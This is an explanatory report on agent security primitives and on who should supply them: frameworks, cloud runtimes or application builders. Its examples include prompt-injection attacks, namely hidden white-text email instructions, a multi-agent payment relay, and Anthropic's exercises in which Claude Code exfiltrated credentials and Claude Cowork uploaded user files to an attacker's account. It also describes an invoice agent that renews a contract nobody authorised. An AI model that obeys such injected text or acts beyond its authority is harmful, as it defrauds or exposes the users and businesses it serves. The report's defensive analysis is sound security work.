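# Which security controls for AI agents should frameworks and cloud runtimes build in, and which should application builders write themselves?

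## What are agent security primitives, and who can supply them?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, in a loop. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can search a mailbox, run a program, change a record or pay someone, so it needs accounts, keys and access rights much like an employee's. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent by the model's ability to decide for itself how to reach a goal, whereas older automation follows a fixed script. Because nobody can list an agent's actions in advance, the people who deploy it add controls that apply whatever the model decides.

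A security primitive is a basic, reusable control, such as a sandbox, an identity, or a permission check. It can come from the library the agent is built on, the cloud service that runs the agent, or the team that builds the application.

### How an agent works

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, which is a short structured text that gives a tool's name and arguments. The harness executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a final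 message.

This design lets ordinary code inspect a requested tool call, and refuse it, before it runs. It also puts whatever a tool returns, including text from strangers, in the same prompt as the developer's instructions.

Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) separates the harness from the environment, meaning the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts. The distinction matters because the harness coordinates work, but buyers easily mistake it for a protective shell. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that isolation depends on where the harness runs and on the controls around it.

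Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent for customer service. A customer emails to say that two of six glasses arrived broken. The agent reads the email, looks up the order, runs a three-line script to calculate a third of the price, calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount, and replies to the customer. To do this, it holds a mailbox login, a database account and a key for the payment provider.

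### What can go wrong

The next email also complains about broken glasses, but it includes a paragraph in white text on a white background with instructions for the agent to refund the last ten orders to a specified account. If the model complies, the shop has suffered a prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows text in a document, web page or message as if it were an instruction.

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely, because a database can treat a field as data and never as a command. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, without distinguishing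 data from commands, so David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

Models vary widely in how often they fall for injected instructions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests in which injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average and fifteen flagship models in 19%, with rates for individual models ranging from 0 to 100%. The tests used mock tools and an independent researcher's own benchmark, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the two averages. Still, a shop that answers thousands of emails a day has a financial reason to choose a cheaper model.

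The attacker in this story never obtained a password. The agent used rights that the shop had given it, which makes it a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. A user told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the output overwrote the billing data. The compiler was acting with both its own authority and the user's, and had no way to specify which one to use for each file.

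Writers on agents use the term in two senses that call for different remedies. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) apply it to an agent that injected content steers towards an attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The hostile email sent to the shop is an example. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term only for a user who reaches a resource through the agent that the agent is permitted to access but the user is not. For example, an ordinary customer might ask the shop's agent for a neighbour's order history, which the agent can retrieve because its database account can open every order. Looking up orders with the customer's own rights solves this second problem, but it doesn't stop the hostile email, because the agent needs the right to issue refunds.

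Splitting the work among several agents makes matters worse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where a user asks one agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. An email in the inbox requests a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service authenticates the finance agent by its valid credential and executes the order, but has no way to detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

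The classic answer is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the rights its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) links the danger of confused agents to violations of this principle, where permissions are broader than the job requires or outlast it. The shop could give its agent a payment key that allows refunds but no other transfers.

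David C relays a stricter rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. Taken literally, this rule removes the refund tool from any agent that reads customers' mail. A shop that wants automatic refunds has to break the rule and find another way to limit what each refund can do.

Code that the model writes can also expose secrets, because it runs with whatever access its process has. If the payment key is in a readable file, a script can read it and send it away. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Along with routine set-up steps, the prompt asked the agent to read a file of cloud credentials, encode it and post it to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of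 25 runs. A filter had nothing anomalous to catch, since the user had entered the prompt. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network connections would have stopped this.

Agents also go wrong without an attacker. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor is approved and the amount is within limits, but nobody authorised the agent to sign a contract. In the shop, the agent might issue the refund twice because the payment provider's confirmation arrived late.

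A rule that allows each order at most one automatic refund, and only to the card that paid, stops both this duplicate and the fraud attempted by email. A check on the call itself works the same way whatever caused the call, a point Mellafe Zuvic makes about hijacked models and models tampered with before delivery.

### Eight controls

The remedies for these failures come down to eight kinds of control.

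- Isolation confines code to a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and networks the code can reach. The refund script can then open the order it works on and little else.
- Outbound network limits restrict the connections that code in the sandbox may open, so that a script with customer data in hand has few places to send it.
- Identity tells other systems which program is calling, and for whom. A running program can prove its workload identity cryptographically; delegated authority is the part of a user's rights that the agent may use on that user's behalf.
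- Credential handling keeps keys and passwords away from the model and its code. One means is a credential proxy, a component outside the sandbox that adds the secret to outgoing requests.
- Tool permissions settle which tools the agent may call and, in the stricter kind, with which arguments. They consist of a policy, which is the set of rules, and an enforcement point, which is code outside the model that every call must pass and that can refuse it.
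- Human approval holds an action back until a person agrees to it. The shop might require it for refunds above €100.
- Records preserve who started the work, what the agent attempted, which rule allowed or blocked it, and what changed as a result.
- Filtering looks for hostile instructions in the text that the agent reads, often with a second, smaller model.

Filtering differs from the other primitives. Anthropic distinguishes limits on what an agent can do from measures that affect only what it tends to do, and a filter that relies on a model's judgment is the second kind. Such a filter will sometimes miss things, so OpenAI advises against relying on an advisory check alone to stop an effect that must never happen automatically.

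### Three suppliers

Hardy's compiler was correct as written, but became dangerous when someone else later gave it permission to write in its own directory. Responsibility for an agent is similarly divided among parties who each have part of the information.

An agent framework, such as LangGraph or the OpenAI Agents SDK, is a code library for building agents. It handles the step where the model's request becomes an action, so it can use the tool's name, the arguments and the conversation so far to pause for approval, record the call or check a refund amount against a limit. But it usually runs inside the agent's own process, so a script that runs beside it and finds the payment key can contact the payment provider directly, without triggering the library's refund check. OpenAI warns more generally that a shell (a tool for running arbitrary commands) combined with unrestricted network access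 can bypass higher-level controls.

Even without an attack, a framework's security controls may not cover every tool an agent uses. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, must include their own safeguards.

The runtime is the service or software that executes the agent and the code it writes, often in a cloud provider's data centre. It can isolate the whole process in a container or virtual machine, and this isolation holds whichever libraries the code uses or avoids. But the runtime can't determine what the agent's actions mean. For example, a €15 refund and a €1,500 refund both appear as encrypted traffic to the same approved address.

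Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork executes code in a virtual machine that can reach only a short list of internet destinations, including Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to work. An attacker's file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The network check allowed the upload because the destination was approved, so the data left even though the sandbox worked as designed. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that rejects any request without the session token issued to that particular virtual machine. The proxy restricts whose account the agent can use, which a list of permitted destinations cannot do.

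A refund rule of that sort depends on what the customer paid, which card was used, and how long the returns period lasts, and only the application builder has these facts. But a builder who writes the rule as another function inside the agent's process inherits the framework's weakness. Mellafe Zuvic lists three places for the same check: within the application, in a separate program on the same machine, or in a central gateway that all calls pass through. By this account, the placement doesn't matter as long as every consequential call passes the check and the model can't influence the policy. That condition is demanding, and meeting it normally requires a network limit if the agent runs its own scripts. Different parties can therefore supply the mechanism and the rule. A cloud provider can operate the gateway while the shop writes the refund policy, a division known in cloud contracts as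 shared responsibility.

### Absent, available, on by default

A framework can "support" human approval without anyone ever seeing an approval request. A control can be absent, so the builder has to write or buy it; available, so it works once the builder switches it on or connects it; or on by default, so it works even if the builder changes nothing.

Mellafe Zuvic found all three states in the public code of LangChain and its sister project LangGraph, two widely used frameworks. A limit on which tools the model can call is on by default. Human approval is available, but the builder has to add it. A check on the actual values in a call, such as the account that will receive the money, is absent. To show what can happen without that check, Mellafe Zuvic connected LangChain to a mock payment system and fed it a fixed model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The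 framework made the change because its input validation checks only that the account number has the right form, which the attacker's number had.

Overviews tend to merge the second state with the third. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what each framework supplies "natively" and credits LangGraph with interrupts before and after any step. The entry is accurate, but the agent pauses only where the builder has placed an interrupt, so the feature offers no protection until the builder uses it.

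A buyer also has to check both whether a control is on by default and what it permits while it runs. The sandbox that Anthropic built for Claude Code denies network access by default, though this protects only commands that run inside the sandbox. The setting follows the old principle of fail-safe defaults, which *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* describes as basing access on permission rather than exclusion. By contrast, a refund tool could have its spending limit on by default and still allow up to €1 million in refunds.

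## What makes a security control worth building in?

A supplier could switch on every control it offers for every customer. With a sandbox, that would do little harm. With a refund limit it would be guesswork, because the supplier doesn't know whether the shop sells wine glasses or pianos. Four questions help to sort the controls:

1. Must the control sit where the model and its code cannot alter it?
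2. Is it the same for most applications?
3. Is a mistake in it hard for the builder to notice?
4. Can someone decide it without knowing what the application is for?

These tests are this report's own synthesis of two papers about system design, from 1975 and 1984, and of what happened when suppliers of ordinary software tried to build security in. A supplier has a reason to provide a control if the answer to the first or third question is yes, and is able to provide it if the answers to the second and fourth are both yes.

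### A guard that the program cannot move

Saltzer and Schroeder picture protection as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who checks everyone who wants to enter. In their simplest example, the hardware stores the start and length of the stretch of memory that a program may use, and checks every memory reference against them. A program that could change these two numbers could bypass the check, so only a supervisor program may change them, and a further mechanism stops other programs from gaining the supervisor's privileges.

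An agent's sandbox has the same weakness. If the shop's refund script can write to the configuration file that lists the folders it may open, the sandbox works only until some script rewrites that list. The agent's scripts should not be able to change that file, the refund policy file, or the log of what the agent did.

Some checks are useful even if an attacker can bypass them. Saltzer and Schroeder note that many computers of their day had features that caught users' mistakes but could not stop a determined person, and they thought it wrong to call this security. Likewise, a duplicate-refund check inside the agent's own process catches an accidental repeat, but a hostile script can go around it.

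A well-placed control must also satisfy the principle of complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because someone may have withdrawn the permission since. A team that adds checks tool by tool will eventually miss a tool. Whoever controls the only route from the agent to its tools can check every call there, and that is more often the operator of a runtime or gateway than the author of the application.

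### Mistakes that nobody notices

If the shop forgets to give its agent access to the order database, the agent fails on the first email and someone quickly fixes the problem. But nobody notices if the shop forgets to block the payroll database, because the agent still answers emails well.

Saltzer and Schroeder base the principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, on how mechanisms fail. A mechanism that grants permissions tends to fail by refusing access, which people notice quickly. One that lists exclusions tends to fail by allowing access, and this can go unnoticed for a long time because normal use doesn't include attempts to do something improper. A builder who only tests whether the application works therefore learns almost nothing about which improper actions it allows. Errors in refund amounts are easier to notice, because customers complain when a refund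 is too small and the accounts eventually show when refunds are too large.

The argument assumes that a builder who meets a refusal will add the one missing permission, but a builder with a deadline may switch off the whole control. Saltzer and Schroeder address this with a separate principle, psychological acceptability: mechanisms should be so easy to use that people apply them routinely. Builders will probably leave a network block on if it names the address it refused, and switch it off if all they see is an unexplained timeout.

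Saltzer and Schroeder also give an argument against building controls in. Their principle of least common mechanism is to minimise whatever all users share and depend on, because a shared mechanism can leak information between users and has to satisfy every one of them. They prefer a library that each user can replace to a procedure in the shared supervisor. Applied literally, this principle would move controls out of the cloud runtime and into the framework, where the agent's code can bypass them. But Saltzer and Schroeder call their principles warnings rather than absolute rules, and two of their own ideas conflict here. A sensible compromise is to keep the shared layer small and put in it only the controls that must be out of the agent's reach.

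### What only the application knows

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, a 1984 paper by Saltzer, Reed and Clark, makes the best-known case for leaving functions to the application. It argues that some functions can work completely and correctly only with the knowledge and help of the application at the ends of a communication system. A lower layer can offer an incomplete version, which may improve performance, but the application still has to implement the full function itself.

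"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file from one computer to another as its main example. The network can drop or alter data, but so can the disk, the memory or the copying program, so a more reliable network removes only one of these threats. The application can deal with all of them by reading the finished copy back from the disk, computing a checksum (a short number derived from the contents), comparing it with the original's, and copying the file again if they differ. With that check in place, a more reliable network only reduces the number of retries.

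People sometimes assume that a lower layer protects more than it does, as programmers did on a network at M.I.T. The network verified a checksum each time data passed from one gateway to the next, so they believed that transmission was reliable. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once per million, and over time it corrupted source files of an operating system. Their owners had to compare the files by hand with old listings. A shop makes the same kind of mistake if it relies on its cloud provider's sandbox to prevent bad refunds.

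Duplicate messages are even closer to the shop's problem. A network can discard a message that it accidentally delivered twice. But if the application sends a request again after a delay, the network handles the two requests as separate messages and has no reason to drop either. Similarly, both of the shop's refund requests are valid, and the second is wrong only because the shop allows one refund per order.

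These cases support the fourth test. The paper also has an example that bears on the second. In a live phone call, a network that guarantees perfect delivery does harm, because the delays disturb the conversation more than a lost fragment of speech would. When the same speech is recorded for later listening, accuracy matters more than short delays, so the opposite design is right. Similarly, a short list of permitted internet addresses suits a refund agent but severely limits a research agent that has to read the open web.

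The end-to-end argument needs care when the application is an agent, though. A file-copying program is built to deliver the intact file its user wants, so it can be trusted to check the file. But an agent that has just followed instructions in a hostile email is poorly placed to check its own behaviour. Saltzer and colleagues allow for a similar case in their discussion of encryption. They argue that applications should encrypt their own messages, because otherwise the network has to hold the keys, the data arrive unprotected, and the application must still verify who sent them. But they accept that a network may also encrypt all traffic automatically, to guard against a misbehaving program that sends out information it shouldn't. They treat this as a separate requirement, and neither form of encryption fully meets both.

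This concern was a side remark in 1984, but it comes up every day with agents. It also affects what counts as the "end". Saltzer and colleagues warn that identifying the end points takes some care. For a refund, the end with the relevant information is the shop's own order and payment code, which has a record of what the customer paid and doesn't act on instructions in emails. The model is at neither end in this sense, even though it starts the transaction.

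### Three verdicts

Saltzer and Schroeder had already described a way to combine a supplier's mechanism with a user's rule. A user might want to allow access to a file only on weekdays between nine and four, or allow changes only if two people agree. An operating system's designer can't foresee every such rule, but the system can let users write programs to guard their own data, and it can guarantee that the data is reachable only through those programs. They called this a protected subsystem, and in 1975 only a few of the most advanced designs attempted it.

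The tests lead to three verdicts.

A supplier should build in a control and turn it on by default if two things are true of it. First, the control is the same for most applications and requires no knowledge of their purpose. Second, either the agent could tamper with a version the builder wrote, or the builder would miss its failure. Keeping one customer's agent out of another customer's memory meets all of these criteria, and no company has a business reason to want otherwise.

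A supplier should build the mechanism and leave the policy to the application builder when many applications need the same mechanism but the right policy depends on the application. A gateway that intercepts each tool call and compares an amount with a limit works the same way for a shop and a hospital, but the right limit differs. Until someone has written a policy, the gateway should follow the principle of fail-safe defaults and refuse any call that changes something.

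The builder should write the control if both the machinery and the rule are specific to the application. Examples include deciding whether a photograph of broken glass supports a refund claim and spotting a customer who reports broken parcels every month. If the control also has to withstand a hijacked agent, the builder must run it somewhere the agent can't reach, such as in the refund service.

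A built-in control may not suit every builder. Saltzer and colleagues cite Butler Lampson's view that an application should always be able to replace a function that a lower layer supplies. For agents, only the builder, not the running agent, should be able to replace a control.

### What developers do with optional security

The case for turning controls on by default depends on the claim that builders leave optional security unused, which password storage is a good way to check. A careful programmer stores not the password but the output of a hash function, a calculation that is easy to perform and very hard to reverse. A thief who copies the database then has to guess each password. The website works the same without this step, so the mistake doesn't show in normal use.

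In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) gave computer science students in Bonn up to eight hours to add user registration to a social network. Half worked with Spring, a web framework with ready-made functions for storing passwords securely. The others used JavaServer Faces (JSF), where they had to write these functions themselves or find a library. The researchers asked half of each group to store the passwords securely and told the rest that the study was about the usability of programming interfaces.

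*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to 40 students. None of the 20 who weren't asked for security stored the passwords securely with either framework, though two tried and gave up. Among the 20 who were asked, seven of the ten using Spring and five of the ten using JSF protected the passwords with at least a hash function. A student in the Spring group who left the passwords unprotected wrote that his tests "worked as expected, I should have covered everything."

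Spring's functions did not help students who never looked for them. Among students who attempted security, Spring may have improved the results. Those using Spring all scored six on a seven-point scale, while those using JSF scored between two and six. But this comparison included few students, and the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several hypotheses.

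Students in a laboratory might not care about imaginary users, and some said they would have done better for a real company. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, therefore posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelancers, almost all of whom believed the job was real. Again, the explicit request made a significant difference. Offering €200 instead of €100 had no detectable effect on the security of the final code. Some freelancers used Base64 to protect the passwords, although anyone can easily reverse that encoding. The study used only JSF, so it can't show whether a more helpful framework would have changed the results.

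In *Don't Blame Developers!*, Naiakshina (2020) adds 36 company developers, who submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students. Asking for security still affected their results, and those who used Spring chose better settings than those who used JSF. In *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers*, Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith (2022) conclude that relative effects carry over from students to professionals but absolute numbers don't. The zero out of twenty is therefore not a forecast for a company's engineering team.

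None of these experiments tested a framework that stores passwords securely by default, because Naiakshina and colleagues could not find one. They suspect this is because a framework can hardly stop a developer from saving arbitrary text. The fourth test applies here, since a framework can't distinguish a password from any other string until the developer identifies it as one.

Finifter and Wagner come closest to comparing automatic and optional protection. According to a summary by Naiakshina and colleagues, Finifter and Wagner examined nine versions of the same web application, written by professional teams in a programming contest. Security features that worked automatically were effective at preventing flaws, but the frameworks' support for password storage went largely unused. Nine programs are a small sample, but this difference matters when deciding which controls to build in.

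Making an optional tool easier to use helps less than one might hope. *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) asked 256 Python developers to complete short encryption tasks with one of five libraries, some of them designed for simplicity. According to Naiakshina and colleagues' summary, fewer than 80% of solutions were secure for most of the libraries, and 20% of the working solutions were insecure although their developers believed they were secure. Simple interfaces and documentation with good examples both helped. The Bonn students' results also suggest that examples matter, since all twelve who stored passwords securely had copied the code from a website. A supplier's sample code can act as a default when the product has none.

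Given these studies, builders who are busy getting an agent to work will probably leave optional controls off, especially controls whose absence breaks nothing. The studies don't show how many builders will do this or how much harm would follow. They also support a simpler remedy than a new default, because asking for security raised the number of secure student solutions from none to twelve out of twenty. Participants wrote the code themselves, so these experiments can't show whether builders who have a model write it would get better or worse security without asking.

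### When suppliers changed the default

Google went beyond offering a good library and adopted design patterns to prevent cross-site scripting, a flaw in which a web page includes text from a stranger and the browser runs it as a program. *Securing the Tangled Web* (Kern, 2014) explains that the flaw is surprisingly hard to prevent in large projects because programmers must remember to neutralise such text everywhere they display it. Google's design patterns confine the potential for such mistakes to a small part of the code, which people can then inspect closely. Kern reports a substantial reduction in these flaws across several Google projects.

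This is the most encouraging precedent for building controls in, though it is a company's account of its own work and not a controlled experiment. Google could require its programmers to follow the patterns, but the supplier of an agent framework can't require that of its users. The method also depends on a reliable way to mark text as harmless data. A framework can do something similar for the arguments of a tool call, for example by ensuring that an order number never runs as a command, but it can't do this for the email that the model reads.

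Since April 2023, Amazon's cloud storage service, S3, has blocked public access to all new storage buckets (containers for files) unless the owner changes the setting. This default fits the tests well. Most buckets have no reason to be public, and an owner can use an exposed bucket for years without noticing, whereas someone whose public website stops loading finds out at once. The change didn't alter existing buckets, which is a reason to get a default right before customers build on it. The case is limited evidence about agents, because whether a bucket is public is a single setting with an obvious safe value, and few decisions about an agent's tools are that simple. It's also impossible to tell from the change alone how many leaks it prevented.

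### Amazon's advice to NIST

In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, asked industry how to secure AI agents. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* summarises the response from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The first principle is to apply secure development practices to every component, including models and prompts, and to re-evaluate components as they change. The second is that traditional security controls still apply. The third is to start with deterministic controls outside the agent, meaning rules that always give the same answer to the same request. The fourth is to give an agent more autonomy, one type of operation at a time, when justified by a record of what it recommended, what a human decided and what happened.

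AWS considers the third principle the most important. It argues that a language model is probabilistic and cannot reliably enforce a limit, even one it has been instructed to respect, because injected text can override the instructions. Restraining an agent through prompts also undermines its ability to adapt to new situations, which is its main attraction. AWS therefore wants a "security box" around the agent that governs its tools, operations and data. Every interaction with the outside world would pass through this box, an application of the older security principle of complete mediation.

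This reasoning is sound but incomplete, and Anthropic's exercise with the stolen cloud credentials supports it. A control needs to be both deterministic and outside the agent, which are separate properties. For example, a refund check in the agent's own process is deterministic but not outside the agent, while a second model that runs on another server and reviews tool calls has the opposite problem.

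AWS also claims more than the argument supports when it writes that "Model manipulation cannot bypass these controls." Manipulated text can't change how a fixed rule works, provided the box has no gaps. But it can still lead the model to make harmful calls that the rule permits, as happened when Claude Cowork uploaded a user's files to an approved address. How much the box limits the damage depends on the policy, and AWS can't write the shop's refund policy. The fourth principle has the same limit, since someone who knows the business has to decide which operations are serious enough to need human approval.

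AWS has a commercial interest in this argument. Its post matches most of the building blocks of the box with features of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the service it sells for running agents. The argument for putting the controls outside the agent still holds, but it doesn't show that they belong in a cloud provider's product. A separate program on the shop's own server could meet the same requirement.

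AWS expects the box to change. It suggests that specialised agents might one day replace some of the fixed rules because they could take account of context that people struggle to put into rules, although some boundaries would probably remain permanent. The risk depends largely on whether such an agent replaces a rule or only adds to it. If it can only refuse calls that the fixed rules would allow, an attacker who fools it gains nothing beyond what those rules already permit. If it can also approve calls that they would refuse, the attacker has a second model to persuade, but no fixed rule limits what that model can approve.

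## Should isolation and network limits be built in?

Isolating an agent starts with a boundary around the code it runs. How strong that boundary is depends largely on what the code shares with the host, the machine it runs on. The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory, files and network connections. Programs use system calls to access these through the kernel, and a program that exploits a kernel flaw can get around every rule the kernel enforces.

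### Kinds of isolation

The isolation method with the least overhead applies rules to an ordinary process. Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that AWS released in 2026 as a preview for Macs, does this with a macOS feature called Seatbelt (Help Net Security, *Strands Box*, 2026). The agent's code uses the host's kernel and disk, and only the rules keep it away from the user's other files. A rule that is too permissive can expose a folder of private documents, and a kernel flaw can expose the whole computer.

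A container gives the code inside it a private view of files, processes and network connections, which hides the host's other programs. But the code still uses the host's kernel, and AWS Labs lists attacks on that kernel among the threats ordinary containers don't protect against. An attacker who succeeds can reach the host and potentially every other container on it. Docker, the company that made containers popular, runs its agent sandboxes in small virtual machines instead. Its president, Mark Cavage, says in Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026) that containers "weren't designed for the level of isolation AI agents demand". He was announcing a product that offers stronger isolation, but the shared kernel is a real weakness.

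gVisor puts a second kernel between the code and the host's. Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox* describes it as a re-implementation of the Linux kernel's interface that runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls itself. An attacker first has to find a flaw in gVisor, and then still faces the host's kernel. AWS Labs puts the start-up delay at 60 to 90 seconds for the first sandbox on each machine.

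WebAssembly doesn't fit neatly on this scale. It is a compact instruction format whose programs can use only their own block of memory and the functions that the surrounding software provides. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how IronClaw, a security-focused personal assistant, runs tools this way and gives them access to one workspace folder and a list of web addresses. The surrounding software runs on the host, so a flaw in it could expose whatever it holds. WebAssembly suits small tools written for it better than an agent that runs arbitrary shell commands.

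A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. AWS developed Firecracker, the best-known software for running microVMs. Code that breaks out of a container inside a microVM reaches only that microVM's kernel, so it can't reach the host or another session (InfoQ, 2026). The microVMs still share the physical hardware and the hypervisor, the software that divides the hardware among them. A flaw in the hypervisor could expose the host and other customers' machines, but the hypervisor gives an attacker much less to exploit than a full kernel does.

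Containers used to start faster than more strongly isolated sandboxes. Docker now claims that its cloud sandboxes start in a few hundred milliseconds, and AWS (2026) advertises "near-instant" launches for Lambda MicroVMs, a service for running untrusted code. Google started, ran and stopped 1,000 of its new Cloud Run sandboxes with an average response of 500 milliseconds, according to @IT's *ミリ秒起動・追加コストゼロでAI生成コードを隔離実行 「Cloud Run sandboxes」公開* (2026). These are all suppliers' own claims, but they leave little reason to choose weaker isolation for speed alone.

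Isolation has other drawbacks. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists three for Nitro Sandboxes, a microVM feature that AWS launched in November 2026. The sandboxes can't use graphics processors, a machine can hold at most five per virtual processor, and they get half the computing power on machines whose processor cores each run two threads. These limits don't matter for a three-line refund script, but an agent that trains models on graphics processors would have to run somewhere else.

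### Moving the harness out of the sandbox

All these methods protect the host from the agent's code, but they don't protect anything else inside the sandbox. In many early designs, that included the harness.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that Claude Managed Agents, the company's hosted service for running agents, originally put the harness, the session record and the code the model generated in one container. If the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers struggled to investigate stuck sessions because the container often held customer data. It also held credentials, and to steal them an attacker only had to inject an instruction that got Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the credentials to start new, unrestricted sessions.

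Anthropic split the service into a session, a harness and a sandbox. The session became a log outside the container, and the harness can only add events to it. The harness also moved out of the container and now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and getting text back. If a sandbox fails, the harness receives an error and can start a new one from a standard recipe. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event.

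OpenAI made a similar change to its Agents SDK in April 2026. In its developer guide *Sandbox Agents*, the builder's application runs the harness, which handles model calls, approvals, audit logs and recovery. The sandbox handles files and commands. OpenAI explains in *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) that if the sandbox fails or expires, the SDK can restore a saved snapshot in a new container and continue from the last checkpoint. The snapshot doesn't include remote storage that the builder has connected to the sandbox.

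Neither design can undo what the agent has already done outside the sandbox. If the shop's sandbox fails just after a script requests a refund, the resumed agent may request it again, so the shop still needs its limit of one refund per order.

Generated code can no longer reach the harness's memory, the log or, with correct set-up, the credentials. The security company Pluto Security examined Claude Managed Agents from the inside in April 2026 and concluded that a hijacked sandbox can't alter the session log. But generated code can still read every file, repository and environment variable that the builder puts in the sandbox. Anthropic's sandbox and network rules also don't cover custom tools, which run in the builder's own application.

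The separation also made the service faster because agents that don't need a sandbox no longer wait for one. Anthropic says that the time to the first piece of a response fell by roughly 60% at the median and by over 90% for the slowest 5% of sessions.

Builders can still undo the separation by running the harness inside the sandbox, which OpenAI notes is convenient for prototypes but puts both behind the same boundary. The SDK also leaves the strength of the sandbox to its provider. OpenAI's guide starts developers on an option called Unix-local, which creates a temporary workspace on their own computer, and then shows how to switch to a Docker container or a hosted service. One supported service is Vercel, whose *Understanding Sandboxes* compares its product to a secure virtual machine. The agent's definition stays the same across these options, so a reviewer can't judge from it how well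 the agent is contained.

### One word, several boundaries

AWS alone uses several isolation boundaries for agents. Its AgentCore service can run them in microVMs that AWS manages, or on "Instances", which are virtual machines rented through EC2 in the customer's own account. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* states that the boundary for Instances is the whole EC2 machine. Each session gets its own machine, but several agents can share a session. AWS warns that running these agents in separate containers or processes does not create a security boundary between them. Any code on the machine can read the credentials of every agent there.

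Suppose the shop runs its email agent and a finance agent in the same session. A hostile email that hijacks the first agent could give the attacker the second one's credentials, even if each agent has its own container. AWS therefore tells customers to put only mutually trusted agents in the same session.

A builder can also give an agent on Instances full administrator rights. These are off by default, and an agent that has them can't share a session with other agents. But it can stop the programs that collect its logs, so the record of an attack may be incomplete.

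Unlike Instances, Nitro Sandboxes make the container a strong boundary. AWS says they give each container the boundary of a hardware-isolated virtual machine. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) explains in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security* that each sandbox has its own kernel and runs beside the customer's EC2 machine, using that machine's processor and memory. The hypervisor can therefore separate the two directly. An "isolated" mode protects the host and its neighbours from the sandbox, and a "confidential" mode also protects the sandbox from the host's administrators. The feature costs nothing extra, but customers must request it for each workload with a line of configuration.

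Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, by contrast, could make the isolation sound weaker than it is, because it calls each session's sandbox a fresh Linux container. Pluto Security found that the actual boundary was gVisor, which had replaced some of the usual container protections. A reviewer who checked only for those protections would have reported a problem that didn't exist.

Even when sessions are strongly isolated from each other, something still has to control who can enter each one. When an application calls an agent on AgentCore, it supplies a session identifier, and AWS checks the identifier's format but not whether it belongs to the user. If the shop's server makes every call under one account and accepts identifiers from customers' browsers, one customer can enter another's session. AWS makes the builder responsible for matching sessions to users. For sensitive services, it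 recommends a separate account for each user or customer group, so that AWS's permission system can enforce the separation.

### Where the code may connect

A script that can't escape its virtual machine can still post customer data to a stranger's website if the machine has open internet access. Suppliers differ in how much network access they allow by default.

| Product | Outbound access by default | According to |
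|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Run sandboxes (preview) | None | @IT |
| Strands Box (preview) | None, unless a rule permits it | Help Net Security |
| Vercel Sandbox | Open for installing packages and calling other services | Vercel |
| Claude Managed Agents | Open | Pluto Security |

Google's sandbox blocks internet access by default, but the builder has to enable the sandbox when deploying the application and then start each untrusted script through it. The builder can give a script internet access by adding a flag to the command that starts it.

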